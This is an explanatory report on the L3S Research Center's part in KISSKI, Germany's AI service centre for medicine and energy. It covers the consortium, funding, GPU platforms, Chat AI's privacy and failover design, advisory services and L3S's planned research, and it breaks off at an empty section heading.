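# The L3S Research Center in KISSKI, Germany's AI service centre for sensitive and critical infrastructures

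## What is KISSKI, and what is L3S's part in it?

KISSKI is a German service centre for artificial intelligence (AI). It offers companies, public bodies and researchers computing power, hosted AI models, advice and training, with a focus on medicine and energy. The name abbreviates the German for "AI service centre for sensitive and critical infrastructures". A critical infrastructure is a facility whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as a hospital or a power grid. The federal research ministry funds the centre and the University of Göttingen leads it. Leibniz University Hannover (LUH) is one of the partners. The L3S Research Center and the university's IT services, LUIS, do most of LUH's share of the work. L3S supplies expertise in AI methods, and LUIS helps to run the computers.

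### Why the ministry set up four centres

KISSKI is one of four AI service centres that the ministry (BMBF until 2025, BMFTR since) began to fund in late 2022. The federal government explained the reasons in detail in *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, a written answer to members of parliament from March 2023. The ministry wanted Germany to have considerably more AI computing power, and researchers and businesses to have access to it. It wanted universities, research institutes and companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, to learn to use, understand and further develop AI applications and build them into their own work. The centres were also meant to do their own research. The government expected them to increase the usable computing power and the number of AI specialists in the medium term.

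The members of parliament had mainly asked about LEAM, the German AI association's proposal for a dedicated computing centre for training very large AI models. They wanted to know whether the four service centres already amounted to such a centre, and whether they would compete with LEAM for computing time, money and staff. The government did not answer that part directly, but the budgets give some idea of the difference. The association estimated that LEAM would need an investment of about 300 million euros, plus some 20 million a year in running costs. The ministry provided 55 million euros until 2025 for all four service centres together, and that money had to pay for research and advice as well as machines.

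At KISSKI's opening event in June 2023, Julian Kunkel, the Göttingen computer scientist who coordinates the project, listed what an organisation needs before it can use AI sensibly: training data, hardware, the expertise to optimise a model and the infrastructure to put it into service. His slides, in KISSKI's *Eröffnungssymposium* (2023), also present the centre as a research project to find out how to set up such a service for users with high demands on security, data protection and reliability. When the ministry announced a second round of funding in August 2025, it still gave the cost and complexity of AI infrastructure as its reason. Small firms and start-ups in particular struggle to get access, according to the announcement, as reported in Silicon Saxony's *BMFTR* (2025).

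### How KISSKI differs from the other three

All four centres combine computing, advice and training, so they differ mostly in emphasis. Karl and Kohlmeyer compare them in *KI-Servicezentrum Berlin-Brandenburg*, a slide presentation about their own centre at the Hasso Plattner Institute.

| Centre | Location | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| KISSKI | Göttingen, Hannover, Kassel | Sensitive and critical infrastructures, medicine and energy |
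| hessian.AISC | Darmstadt | AI that people can explain, that generalises and that adapts to its context |
| WestAI | Bonn, Aachen, Jülich, Dortmund, Paderborn | Large and transferable models, and models that handle several kinds of data |
| Berlin-Brandenburg centre | Hasso Plattner Institute | Education and advice, use of AI in business and society |

hessian.AISC and WestAI concentrate on kinds of AI model, and the Berlin-Brandenburg centre on teaching and advice. KISSKI alone has a focus on particular sectors, and these are sectors with data that their owners cannot easily hand over. The terms of use that Karl and Kohlmeyer give for the Berlin-Brandenburg centre show why this matters. Access is free for pilot projects, but users may not run finished products there, and their data should be anonymised or synthetic. A hospital that wanted to work with identifiable patient records would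 have to look elsewhere. KISSKI's *Overview of all services* includes an isolated part of the computing cluster for exactly such data.

Another reason for choosing medicine and energy is the amount of data in both fields. GWDG's *AI service centre for sensitive and critical infrastructures*, a project page by Göttingen's computing centre, cites the growing number of sensors and, in the power grid, the many small generators and consumers that operators can no longer oversee by hand. In medicine, KISSKI's *Target Group* lists hospitals, health insurers, associations of doctors and medical research institutes, as well as smaller companies in biotechnology, pharmaceuticals, medical technology and digital health. GWDG describes the centre as open to requests from other disciplines too, if they fit its aims.

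### What L3S is

L3S is a research centre for AI and digital transformation. LUH and the Technical University of Braunschweig run it jointly, and L3S (2025) counts more than 30 professors as members. They do basic research on AI and develop methods for practical use, especially in medicine, mobility, production and education. They also study the effects of digitalisation and base recommendations for business, politics and society on that work. Most of the research is in computer science, but members also come from law, sociology and philosophy.

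L3S members can also hold posts elsewhere in the university. Bodo Rosenhahn, who coordinates the Hannover side of KISSKI, heads LUH's Institute for Information Processing and is also a director at L3S. This overlap often makes it hard to distinguish L3S's work from LUH's.

On paper the partner is LUH. The University of Göttingen's *Innovative services for artificial intelligence* (2022), the press release that announced the project, names five institutions:

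- the University of Göttingen
- GWDG, which is the computing centre of that university and the IT competence centre of the Max Planck Society
- LUH
- aQua, a Göttingen company for research and consulting on quality in health care
- the Fraunhofer Institute for Energy Economics and Energy System Technology (Fraunhofer IEE) in Kassel

The grant number that GWDG gives ends in the letters A to E, which would fit one part of the grant for each of the five partners. The Göttingen list does not name L3S as a separate partner. *AI for All*, an L3S article on its work for KISSKI, nevertheless describes the project as one of the University of Göttingen, L3S and others, without mentioning LUH as the partner. This shorthand is convenient, but it can give L3S credit for work that LUIS or other parts of the university did.

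### Who does what

According to its German consortium page, KISSKI divides the work by type of expertise. L3S and the Campus Institute Data Science (CIDAS) contribute AI methods. CIDAS is a Göttingen body that connects more than 100 people from the university's faculties and the local Max Planck institutes.

GWDG and LUIS operate the computers together. GWDG is much larger, serving more than 100,000 users across Germany, and already ran supercomputers for the national high-performance computing network and the German Aerospace Center. LUIS has been the Hannover university's central IT provider since 1971 and had long operated medium-sized clusters for research and teaching, with a total of around 10,000 processor cores.

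The University Medical Center Göttingen (UMG) contributes medical knowledge, and its data integration centre makes data from more than seven million cases available for research. aQua, which has analysed health data since 1995, provides the link to industry in the health field. For energy, the consortium relies on Fraunhofer IEE, which has applied AI in the energy industry for more than 20 years and developed forecasts of power generation and consumption with Germany's transmission grid operators.

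In this arrangement, L3S identifies which method suits a problem and helps users apply it. It does not have the machines or the patient or grid data. In *AI for All*, L3S describes its role as methods expertise, customised training and consulting projects with companies. The subjects range from automated machine learning (software that chooses a model and its settings in place of an expert) to explainable AI.

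### Hannover's part as planned in 2022

L3S's announcement of KISSKI, *New Joint Project*, put Hannover's contribution at twelve scientists from LUH but did not say how many of them worked at L3S. A sizeable share probably did, because their subjects, which included optimising model settings and representing data efficiently, are close to L3S's own research. Göttingen announced fifteen scientists from the university, the UMG and CIDAS.

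Rosenhahn was to coordinate the project at LUH. In 2022 L3S introduced him as a member of the centre; in the later article he is "Director at L3S" and coordinates L3S's activities in KISSKI. His task is probably mostly the same, although the later description refers to the research centre instead of the university. Kunkel, who is also GWDG's deputy director for high-performance computing, is responsible for the consortium as a whole.

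Hannover was also to receive hardware. According to the L3S announcement, both universities would get extensive funding for the core infrastructure, two separate clusters with graphics processors. At the time, Rosenhahn emphasized two aims. Calculations should continue in Hannover without interruption if the Göttingen site failed, and the researchers should develop machine learning methods that need less energy and therefore cost less. The first aim depends largely on the operators, GWDG and LUIS, while the second is the kind of research L3S does.

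### Money and dates

The ministry granted KISSKI 17 million euros for three years, a little under a third of the 55 million for all four centres. At the opening event, Anne-Christin Hauschild of the UMG put the computing resources at more than 10 million euros. If all of that came out of the grant, less than 7 million euros remained for the staff of all five partners. Neither L3S nor the University of Göttingen stated LUH's share when they announced the project.

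Sources give different dates for the project. GWDG lists a first phase from 1 October 2022 to 31 December 2025 and a second from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. The University of Göttingen's *KISSKI*, a page by its Chair of Information Management, gives September 2022 to December 2026. GWDG's dates are the better ones to follow because they are exact to the day, separate the two phases, and match the end dates reported by other centres. WestAI continues until the end of 2027, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Extension of the WestAI Service Center Until 2027* (2026), and *Federal funding for hessian.AI Service Center until 2027* gives the same final year for Darmstadt. L3S dated the start of funding to the beginning of November 2022, when the partners made the project public.

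According to GWDG's dates, the first phase lasted three years and three months, slightly longer than the three years originally announced. It is unclear whether the ministry added money for the extra months. Neither GWDG's project description nor the ministry's message of August 2025 includes a figure for the second phase, so the 17 million euros can't be taken as the cost of KISSKI up to 2027.

KISSKI offers researchers free computing and consulting only while its funding lasts. The consortium wanted from the start to keep the service running after the funding ends, and the Göttingen chair is responsible for checking whether the business model can support that.

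### How the consortium has changed

KISSKI's English and German consortium pages differ. Both are undated, but the German one is evidently later because it introduces a new member. On the older English page, Hannover institutions had a role in every part of the project. L3S handled methods, LUIS handled operation, Hannover Medical School (MHH) supplied medical knowledge alongside the UMG, and LUH's energy research centre, Leibniz Research Centre Energy 2050 (LiFE), covered energy alongside Fraunhofer IEE.

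The German page omits LiFE and adds HAWK, a university of applied sciences and arts with sites in Göttingen, Hildesheim and Holzminden. KISSKI lists HAWK among the suppliers of AI methods, next to L3S and CIDAS, but the more detailed entry describes a design team that contributes experience with digital applications and publicity material. The same team developed HAWKI, an interface through which universities can use language models in line with data protection rules. HAWK's role therefore overlaps little with that of L3S.

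The position of the MHH is less clear. The German page still names it among the Hannover partners but gives it no task and no separate entry. In the undated introductory slides *KISSKI Einstiegsberatung*, however, Safenreider offers users help from the MHH, the UMG and aQua, for example with models that support clinical decisions. The slides list OpenAI's GPT-5 among the available language models, so they date from August 2025 or later. KISSKI's health page also names the MHH and the UMG as responsible partners for hospital routine data. The newer consortium page alone does not show that the MHH has left. It more probably remains available for individual requests without a defined share of the work, though these mentions could also be old text that nobody has updated.

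The slides list Fraunhofer IEE for energy, which is consistent with LiFE's departure. Energy expertise now comes from Kassel and medical expertise mainly from Göttingen, which leaves Hannover with AI methods at L3S and computer operation at LUIS. The course list in KISSKI's service catalogue, with dates from December 2024 to June 2025, suggests a similar division on a small scale. GWDG organises nine of the ten entries, and LUH organises the tenth, an online self-study course on automated machine learning.

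## What computing power and advice can users get?

KISSKI's two main computer systems are a training platform, where users build AI models or adapt existing ones, and an inference platform, where finished models answer requests. Both consist of GPU nodes, which are servers with four graphics processors (GPUs) each. The GPUs are Nvidia A100s and the newer H100s. The table combines the training and inference entries in KISSKI's *Computing Resources*.

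| Platform | Site | Nodes | GPUs | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Göttingen | 35 | 140 A100 | 80 GB |
| Training | Göttingen | 11 | 44 H100 | 94 GB |
| Inference | Göttingen | 12 | 48 H100 | 80 GB |
| Inference | Hannover | 9 | 36 H100 | 80 GB |

Göttingen therefore has 232 of the 268 GPUs.

### The training platform

KISSKI's *Management*, an early set of posters on the project's work packages, lists only the 35 A100 nodes for training, bought in 2022, so the 11 H100 nodes evidently came later. KISSKI's *HammerHAI Trainings Plattform* still listed both figures in August 2026. Customers of HammerHAI, one of the European Union's AI Factories, can use the same machines.

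Users can't count on all of these nodes. In August 2026 GWDG's *GPU Partitions*, a guide to the job queues, listed only 24 A100 nodes and 8 H100 nodes for KISSKI users, or 128 GPUs instead of 184. Kunkel (2025), in *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland*, gave a much higher figure of 63 A100 nodes. The training nodes belong to Grete, a GWDG cluster with more than 100 GPU nodes that other groups also use, and many nodes serve several queues at once, so Kunkel probably included nodes that other projects paid for. The figures of 35 and 11 are the best count of what KISSKI installed, but GWDG's list is a better guide to what a user's job can run on.

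Users submit their work as jobs to Slurm, a program that queues them and starts each one when enough nodes are free. A KISSKI job can use up to 16 nodes and run for up to 48 hours. For longer training, users have to save their progress and continue in a new job. For small tests, GWDG splits some A100s into slices so that several people can share one GPU.

### The inference platform

Models that answer requests have to stay available, unlike jobs on the training platform, which end. Kubernetes, which the inference platform uses alongside Slurm, is designed for this. It runs each model in containers, which package all the software the model needs. According to the posters, every model gets its own web address, and Kubernetes adds or removes containers as demand changes. Several small models can share a GPU. KISSKI also synchronises the storage in Göttingen and Hannover, so both sites have the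 same models and data.

Chat AI, KISSKI's language-model service, uses a scheduler that its developers built on Slurm. It runs on 21 GPU servers paid for by KISSKI, according to Kunkel, Glißmann and Safenreider (2025) in *KI*. The inference platform also has 21 nodes, so anyone else who wants to run a model there probably has to share the machines with Chat AI.

How much of the platform a model needs depends mainly on its size. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and at 16 bits each weight takes two bytes. By this report's own arithmetic, a model with 24 billion weights needs about 48 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU, with some memory left for the text it is processing. A model with 235 billion weights, such as the largest Qwen 3 model on Safenreider's slides, needs about 470 GB. One node has 320 GB, so the model must be spread over two. At 8 bits per weight, it would need 235 GB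 and fit on a single node, possibly with some loss of quality.

### What happens if Göttingen fails

KISSKI calls the inference platform geo-redundant, meaning it runs at two distant sites and one can take over if the other fails. In the design shown on the posters, the sites replicate the models between them, and each has its own interface for requests.

If Göttingen failed, 36 of the 84 inference GPUs would remain, or 43% (again own arithmetic). The nine Hannover nodes could hold at most four models that need two nodes each, with one node left for everything else. At busy times users would have to wait longer, or the operators would have to switch off some models. Training would stop until Göttingen was running again, because the training platform has no second site. If Hannover failed, 57% of the inference GPUs would remain.

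Before most of the hardware was in place, L3S reported Rosenhahn's statement that calculations could "continue seamlessly" in Hannover. That is plausible for inference, though with less than half the capacity, but it is not true for training on the platform KISSKI eventually built.

KISSKI and GWDG do not appear to have published a test of the switch to Hannover or a case in which Hannover took over. Some evidence suggests that the second site does not prevent every interruption. GWDG reported Chat AI as unavailable because of technical problems on 13 December 2025. The notice gives no cause, and a software fault could affect both sites at once, so the outage does not prove that the failover failed. In April 2026, GWDG's *Chat AI Community Meeting* (2026) warned users that an overnight test on one node could make one model temporarily unavailable. That model probably had no second copy elsewhere.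 At the same meeting, GWDG announced a move to new infrastructure that should handle more users.

According to KISSKI, GWDG's data centre has staff on site from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. at weekends, a total of 86 of the 168 hours in a week. The computers keep running at other times, but nobody is there to look after them. This is enough for a research group, but a hospital or grid operator that relies on a model at night would need its own fallback.

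### The "innovative architectures"

The announcement of 2022 also promised "various innovative architectures" besides the GPUs. Most of these are now in GWDG's Future Technology Platform, a collection of test systems that is separate from the main computers. In November 2026, GWDG's *Future Technology Platform* listed, among others:

- Graphcore processors, which are specialised for neural networks
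- Intel's Gaudi2 accelerator
- ET-SoC-1, a chip with the open RISC-V design
- neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells and exchange short pulses
- Nvidia's GH200, which combines a conventional processor with a GPU

KISSKI also offers FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rearrange for a particular task. According to the posters, these are in Hannover, and the Graphcore and neuromorphic hardware is in Göttingen. Holger Blume, who works at L3S and at LUH's Institute of Microelectronic Systems, leads the research comparing the types of hardware. The researchers aim to build a model that predicts which hardware suits a given neural network, based on tests of single operations, parts of networks and complete applications.

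The main attraction of these systems is their lower energy use. According to the posters, Graphcore hardware is more efficient than GPUs but less flexible. Neuromorphic chips are useful for data that changes over time, but some common machine learning methods are hard to run or train on them.

The sources do not confirm that all the planned hardware was installed. The posters mention systems from the manufacturer SambaNova, but the later lists do not include them. GWDG announced a test board for the neuromorphic SpiNNaker2 system and expected a larger installation in late 2024. Kunkel still listed SpiNNaker as research hardware in September 2025, but did not say whether he meant the test board or the larger installation.

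The Future Technology Platform is mainly for researchers and developers. Users need an account from an affiliated institution, and GWDG excludes student accounts and privately registered accounts. Other organisations have to send an enquiry. A company that only wants to run a model is better off with the ordinary GPUs.

### From first enquiry to prototype

Many companies come to KISSKI without a clear project. They can book an initial consultation on the website or write an email. KISSKI offers one consultation for energy and health and another for all other sectors, both for clients without practical experience. The company and the advisers then look for a use case, a specific task that AI could do with the available data. For example, a small wind farm operator that has years of sensor readings but has never used AI might use it to recognise early signs of damage in a turbine.

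If the idea seems feasible, KISSKI then offers specialist advice. Energy companies can get help with preparing data, choosing a model and evaluating their plans. The advice for health companies also covers data from health insurers, the rules for software that counts as a medical device, and the design of studies to show that a product works. This advice is probably the most distinctive part of the catalogue, since a start-up can rent GPUs elsewhere but may not know what evidence a regulator expects.

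Staff can also attend courses. The catalogue includes a two-day online course on building and deploying neural networks, an introduction to the KISSKI computers, and a course for people who have never used a Linux command line. The latest course with a fixed date was in June 2025, so companies should ask for current ones. Some of the partners' own courses cost money.

A company can develop its own solution with support from KISSKI's experts, or the experts can develop all or part of it themselves. The company can then run the result on KISSKI's computers or its own. According to the posters, Axel Braun of Fraunhofer IEE is in charge of the development work.

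The extent of this support is less certain. The catalogue describes everything from first prototypes to "turnkey AI solutions". However, GWDG's *KISSKI Application Process* limits staff support to one week per project, and requests for advice take longer to process because an employee has to be free. A week is enough to assess an idea or perhaps build a simple demonstration, but not to finish a medical or energy product. Kunkel estimates that turning a prototype into a production service takes more than ten times the effort. In November 2026 the project's home page, *AI Service Center for Sensitive and Critical Infrastructures*, advertised only "prototypical development", which seems more realistic than turnkey solutions. Companies should plan to do most of the later work themselves or pay someone else for it.

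### Applying for computing time

Users must apply separately for computing time and need an account with the Academic Cloud, the login system that many German universities share. Companies can register too. In the application form, applicants briefly describe the project and state its duration, the storage it needs and the number of GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a node with four GPUs uses 672 GPU-hours in a week.

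GWDG approves requests below 25,000 GPU-hours almost immediately and checks larger ones more closely. Each project can receive up to 50,000 GPU-hours and last a year, with one extension of up to another year. An allowance of 25,000 GPU-hours is generous for a small company, as it would keep one four-GPU A100 node busy for about eight and a half months (own arithmetic). The same allowance lasts for only about 14,300 GPU-hours on H100s, because GWDG deducts 262.5 units for an hour on an H100 and 150 for an hour on an A100. On the main KISSKI queues, GWDG also deducts time for all four GPUs in a node, even if a job needs only one.

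KISSKI's *first steps* explains that, after approval, users upload a digital key, log in through a command line and submit their jobs to the Slurm scheduler. People without this experience can take the introductory course or use Chat AI in a browser. They can also use the Chat AI application form to request access through a programming interface, adaptation of a model to their own data, or hosting for their own model.

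### Who pays

Both platforms are open to researchers, companies and public institutions. In *Target group start-ups and SMEs*, KISSKI promises start-ups and small and medium-sized companies the same free computing and consulting that researchers get during the funding phase. It makes no such general promise to large companies or public authorities. They may still get a free pilot project, since Glißmann (2025), in *KI-Dienste an der Georg-August-Universität Göttingen*, lists free pilot projects as a task of the AI service centres without restricting them to small firms. They should ask about the price before they start.

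Only some of the language models are free. In September 2025 Chat AI had 18 open models and 10 that cost money. By August 2026, KISSKI's *Offers for other sectors* also included commercial models from external cloud providers, including for programming tools such as Claude Code. According to a notice on KISSKI's home page in November 2026, GWDG restricted the use of external models because of the cost after demand rose sharply.

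Kunkel put the total funding at 23 million euros until December 2027, 6 million more than the original grant. This supports the later of the two end dates the partners have given. A project starting now could therefore have a free first year, but an extension would run into 2028, when KISSKI may have to charge for its services or reduce them. Companies that want to build a product on KISSKI's computers would need to allow for either change.

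### What L3S offers

Rosenhahn and Anne-Christin Hauschild of the UMG lead KISSKI's consulting work together. L3S offers courses tailored to a company's size and industry, and companies can currently book its services free of charge. Its advice covers several methods:

- **AutoML** is short for automated machine learning. According to the posters, LUH and L3S planned a version that weighs several goals at once. It would give users a choice of models, for example a very accurate one and a slightly less accurate one that needs much less energy.
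- **Anomaly detection** learns what normal data looks like and reports anything unusual. This suits the wind farm, because damage is rare and the company probably has few examples of it. L3S planned to extend a method developed for images to text and other types of data.
- **Process optimisation** looks for better settings for a machine or production line, such as its temperature or speed.
- **Explainable AI** shows people why a model gave a particular output. An engineer could check whether a warning was due to a real vibration or a faulty sensor.

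L3S also advises on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. This can spare a small company from labelling thousands of sensor readings or images by hand, which takes time and expert knowledge.

These services are hard to find in KISSKI's catalogue. The overview of all services lists AutoML consulting and pattern recognition but does not name L3S as the provider of either. L3S staff probably provide both, since they match tasks that the posters assign to LUH and L3S. The overview names LUH only for its self-study course. The general description of the consulting services mentions explainable AI, while anomaly detection and process optimisation have no entries of their own.

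Manufacturers are likely to find even less. L3S's advice on machines and production would be particularly useful to them, but the August 2026 list for sectors outside energy and health includes neither AutoML consulting nor pattern recognition. KISSKI may have moved these entries to another sector or dropped them. A manufacturer that wants L3S's help may need to contact L3S directly or ask for it in the initial consultation.

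## How is the AI meant to be secure and reliable in medicine and energy?

Hospitals and grid operators need four things from an AI service:

- Patient and grid data stay confidential.
- The service is available when staff need it.
- The model's outputs are dependable enough to act on.
- Doctors and engineers can check the reasons for an output.

A service can do well on one of these demands and badly on another. A model on a well-protected server can still get a drug dose wrong, and an accurate model is no use during an outage. The demands differ from AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because even a simple fault detector that pursues no goals can leak data or miss a fault. In KISSKI, confidentiality and availability depend mostly on the operators, GWDG and LUIS. L3S's research is more about dependable outputs and reasons that people can check.

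### The path of a Chat AI request

Suppose a doctor asks Chat AI to shorten a discharge letter and chooses a model hosted in Göttingen. Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues (2024), in *Chat AI*, explain how GWDG built the service. In their design, the request takes this route:

1. The doctor logs in with an Academic Cloud account. A web server attaches the account's email address to the request.
2. A gateway passes the request to a proxy, a program that keeps an encrypted connection to the GPU cluster open at all times.
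3. A script at the entrance to the cluster looks up which GPU nodes are running the chosen model and picks one at random.
4. The model processes the letter, and the answer returns to the doctor's browser.

In GWDG's tests, the first part of the answer arrived about 50 milliseconds after the request left the web server. The developers attribute about 23 of those milliseconds to the route itself, a delay that users would hardly notice.

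The web server is the weak point because anyone on the internet can reach it and it holds the key for connecting to the cluster. GWDG therefore restricted this key to a single command, which starts the script at the cluster's entrance. An attacker who stole the key could send requests to the language models but should not be able to run other programs on the cluster. The attacker could also read messages passing through the web server until somebody noticed, but not older conversations, because GWDG does not keep them.

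Some of these components have probably changed since. In January 2026, Hördt (2026) presented replacements for the gateway and the proxy and expected Chat AI to move to them by the middle of the year. The rules on storage are in GWDG's *Data Privacy Notice*:

| Data | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | Server that runs the model | Only during processing |
| Conversation history | User's browser | See below |
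| Date, user ID, length of request and answer | GWDG | One year |
| IP address, browser, operating system | GWDG's log files | No period given |
| Documents uploaded as a searchable collection | GWDG | Until the person who uploaded them deletes them |

According to the privacy notice, a user's input is no longer available after the browser session ends. But GWDG's user guide, *Chat AI*, describes a button for deleting stored conversations, which suggests that they aren't deleted automatically. Staff using a shared computer in a hospital ward should therefore press it.

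Uploaded documents need more care. Chat AI can search a collection of them, called an Arcana, and use them in its answers. GWDG warns that anyone with access to an Arcana can access the knowledge in it. An Arcana is therefore suitable for treatment guidelines or turbine manuals, but not for a hospital's patient records.

Organisations also need a contract before someone else processes personal data for them. Boehme lists such agreements for the Chat AI backend among KISSKI's services. In a description of the platform, Kirchner (2024) also mentions certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate is useful to a hospital's data protection officer, but it covers how an organisation handles security risks, not whether a model's answers are right.

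### Models hosted elsewhere

Some of the models in Chat AI run in Hannover, and GWDG labels them "LUIS". Neither Hannover nor Göttingen stores the text after processing. Models labelled "Research Partner" run on other institutions' computers. GWDG has contracts with these partners but forwards requests to them unfiltered, and people use the models at their own risk.

The commercial models come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For those that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, GWDG removes the user's identity but not personal details in the text. If a discharge letter contains the patient's name, Microsoft receives the name too. Microsoft may log a request for up to 30 days if its software suspects misuse, and GWDG acknowledges that the software can wrongly flag legitimate requests. A medical question about drugs or injuries could plausibly be flagged this way. *ChatAI*, a University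 of Bremen guide for its staff and students, describes 30-day storage as the normal case. GWDG's account is more detailed, but a hospital should plan as if 30-day storage were normal.

GWDG's pages are also inconsistent about "memories", the notes that Chat AI keeps about earlier conversations. The user guide states that memories do not affect external models, but according to the privacy notice, GWDG forwards them to the external provider along with the conversation. It is safer for users who handle confidential material to switch the memory off before choosing an external model.

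Even a model in Göttingen can send data elsewhere if the user turns on web search. The model then writes a search query, which goes to a company such as Google and may contain details from the conversation. Web search is off by default, and Chat AI shows a warning. According to the Bremen guide, a green lock marks internal models and a yellow warning sign marks external ones.

Doosthosseini and colleagues criticised other university chat services for sending every request to OpenAI under a shared account, which they considered limited privacy because a third party still receives the text. Chat AI's external models also send text to a third party, and only the models hosted by GWDG and LUIS avoid this.

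### Why GWDG restricted external models in 2026

GWDG restricted the external models because of their cost, not data protection. According to GWDG's news page *artificial intelligence*, GWDG had subsidised the models for its members, while customers with service contracts paid for their own use. When demand rose, KISSKI's *Recent News* announced that GWDG would switch off Claude Opus 4.6, an expensive Anthropic model, on 17 April 2026.

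Usage limits for all external providers' models followed on 25 May. GWDG's *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models* (2026) gives the reasons as long-term sustainability and fair access, since the AI services were developing from a KISSKI research project into a core part of GWDG's work. The limits apply first to whole organisations and later also to groups within them. Organisations with a contract get the limits set out in it. In 2024, a limited budget had already led GWDG to offer OpenAI's models only to users in Lower Saxony and members of Max Planck institutes, according to its *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability*.

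Hospitals that already use only the internal models lose nothing through these limits, but they have to accept that the newest models may arrive late or not at all. At GWDG's *AI Community Meeting* (2026) in April, the Chat AI team gave the example of GLM-5.1, an open model that needs eight Nvidia H200 processors. KISSKI's own nodes each have four older processors. The team put stability and reliability ahead of offering the latest models quickly.

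### Protection for the most sensitive data

The ordinary service is not secure enough for some data, because someone who controls the web server can read messages as they pass through it. GWDG has developed a hardened version for what it calls data class D. *Announcement Class D Support*, published by GWDG, says that messages stay encrypted until they reach an isolated server that runs the model. Neither administrators nor outsiders should be able to read them in transit or in storage.

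This closes the gap that the developers described in 2024. Hördt dates the technical breakthrough to 2025, but GWDG offered the new version only as a beta for pilot projects. Kunkel was "confident" that it met the requirements for sensitive data. GWDG's announcement does not mention an outside security test. A hospital should ask for one before it sends identifiable patient data.

### Keeping the service running

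Besides the second site in Hannover, Chat AI can replace failed models. Slurm does not check whether a language model still responds, so Chat AI's own scheduler compares the running models with a list of those that should be available and starts any that are missing. The connection between the web server and the cluster triggers this check every five seconds. If many people use a model at once, the scheduler starts more copies of it.

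A replacement is not ready immediately because Slurm first has to find a free node, and loading a large model into GPU memory can take several minutes. If the model had only one copy, its users would have to wait or switch to another model. With a second copy running, they might notice only slower answers.

Planned changes can also cause problems. By April 2026 GWDG had removed the Qwen 3 series, which included one of the largest models in Chat AI. A hospital that had tested its instructions on Qwen 3 would have had to repeat the tests on a successor, because another model can answer the same question differently. GWDG announces such changes in advance and wants to keep older models for longer. An organisation that needs the same model for years is probably better off asking KISSKI to host its own copy.

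### What the partners offer in medicine and energy

In medicine, Safenreider offers clinical decision support from the UMG, aQua and the MHH. This support includes predictive models and methods for explaining their results. For example, a model might learn from past cases to estimate a patient's risk of a complication based on age, diagnoses and laboratory values. A doctor would then decide whether the patient needs closer monitoring.

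Safenreider names no hospital that uses such a model and gives no measured results, so this remains an offer rather than a proven use. KISSKI also refers to a success story from non-profit research into Lyme disease, but the announcement does not describe the method or outcome. L3S has no visible role in either.

Safenreider's slides give a more specific example for energy. EnergyXpert is a chat system with a knowledge base that explains technical terms, energy law and the rules for exchanging data in the energy market. It includes its sources, so users can check an answer against the text of the law. This helps because a language model can produce invented rules that sound as certain as real ones. GWDG itself warns that Chat AI's answers "may be completely incorrect". Safenreider doesn't say who built EnergyXpert or how often its answers are correct.

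The best-documented case is a method for detecting solar panels from the air, developed by Fraunhofer IEE. The district of Oberallgäu in Bavaria used it to find roofs without panels. Staff at the district office trained the model further until it could recognise existing panels in freely available aerial photographs. They then combined the results with the district's records of how much electricity each roof could produce. By December 2025, homeowners in four pilot municipalities had received information about their roofs, according to Landkreis Oberallgäu's *Landkreis treibt mit KI-Projekt den Ausbau der Dach-Photovoltaik voran* (2025).

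*Remote Sensing-Driven Machine Learning Methods in the Field of Energy System Analysis* (Kleebauer, 2024) summarises two earlier Fraunhofer IEE studies that show how such a model can work. In one, the researchers generated 100,000 training examples automatically from existing location data, which saved most of the work of marking panels by hand. In the other, they trained a model on images from drones, aircraft and satellites to classify each pixel as solar panel or background. People can use this model in free mapping software without programming. The district probably used it or a similar one, since its own staff could adapt it.

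Neither Kleebauer's summary nor the district's press release gives an accuracy figure. Oberallgäu had already reached more than 80% of its 2035 target for rooftop solar power, but the district doesn't attribute this to the AI. L3S had no visible part in the project. It was also an easy case for security, because the photographs are public and the worst likely mistake is sending a letter to someone who already has panels. A model that reads patient records or helps to run a power grid has to meet much higher standards.

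### When most alarms are false

One reason for the higher standards is that serious faults are rare. For example, if one in 10,000 readings from a wind turbine sensor indicates a real fault, a detector that catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings will raise about 100 false alarms for every fault it catches.

In a million readings there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. There are also 999,900 normal readings, and it flags 9,999 of those. Of the 10,098 alarms in total, only 99 are real:

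99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

With a reading every ten minutes, 10,000 readings take about 69 days. In that time, the operator would get roughly 100 false alarms and one real one. After a few weeks of pointless inspections, staff might start to ignore the alarms, including the real one.

A better result requires far fewer false alarms. If the detector flagged only one normal reading in 10,000 and still caught 99% of faults, about half of its alarms would be real. Waiting for two alarms in a row would have a similar effect if the errors are independent, but a broken sensor will keep producing the same wrong reading. Hospitals face the same problem when they screen many healthy people for a rare disease, so they should check what share of a model's alarms are real in their own data, as well as what share of cases it catches.

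### What L3S planned to research

When KISSKI started, L3S named four research subjects for the Hannover team: hyperparameter optimisation, reconfigurability, data science and efficient representations of data. Some of these also serve Rosenhahn's aim of reducing energy use.

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of a network or how much it changes after each mistake. Good settings can make a detector much more accurate, but finding them can take a lot of computing time. With four settings and five possible values for each, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so testing them all at one GPU-hour each would take 625 GPU-hours. Hyperparameter optimisation uses the results of early tests to choose the next ones, so it can usually find good settings with far fewer tests and less energy.

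L3S did not explain "reconfigurability" in its announcement. The term most likely refers to the FPGAs that KISSKI placed in Hannover, which are chips whose circuits can be rearranged. A circuit designed for one neural network can need less energy than a GPU, which has to suit many different tasks. The lower energy use might be useful for a detector that runs all day at a remote wind farm.

An efficient representation describes data with fewer numbers while keeping the information that matters for the task. For example, a model could use the strength of a few frequencies in a turbine's vibrations instead of every vibration measurement. It would need less memory and computing time, and engineers could understand its input more easily. But too much compression can remove the faint signal of an early fault.

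### An image classifier that shows its reasons

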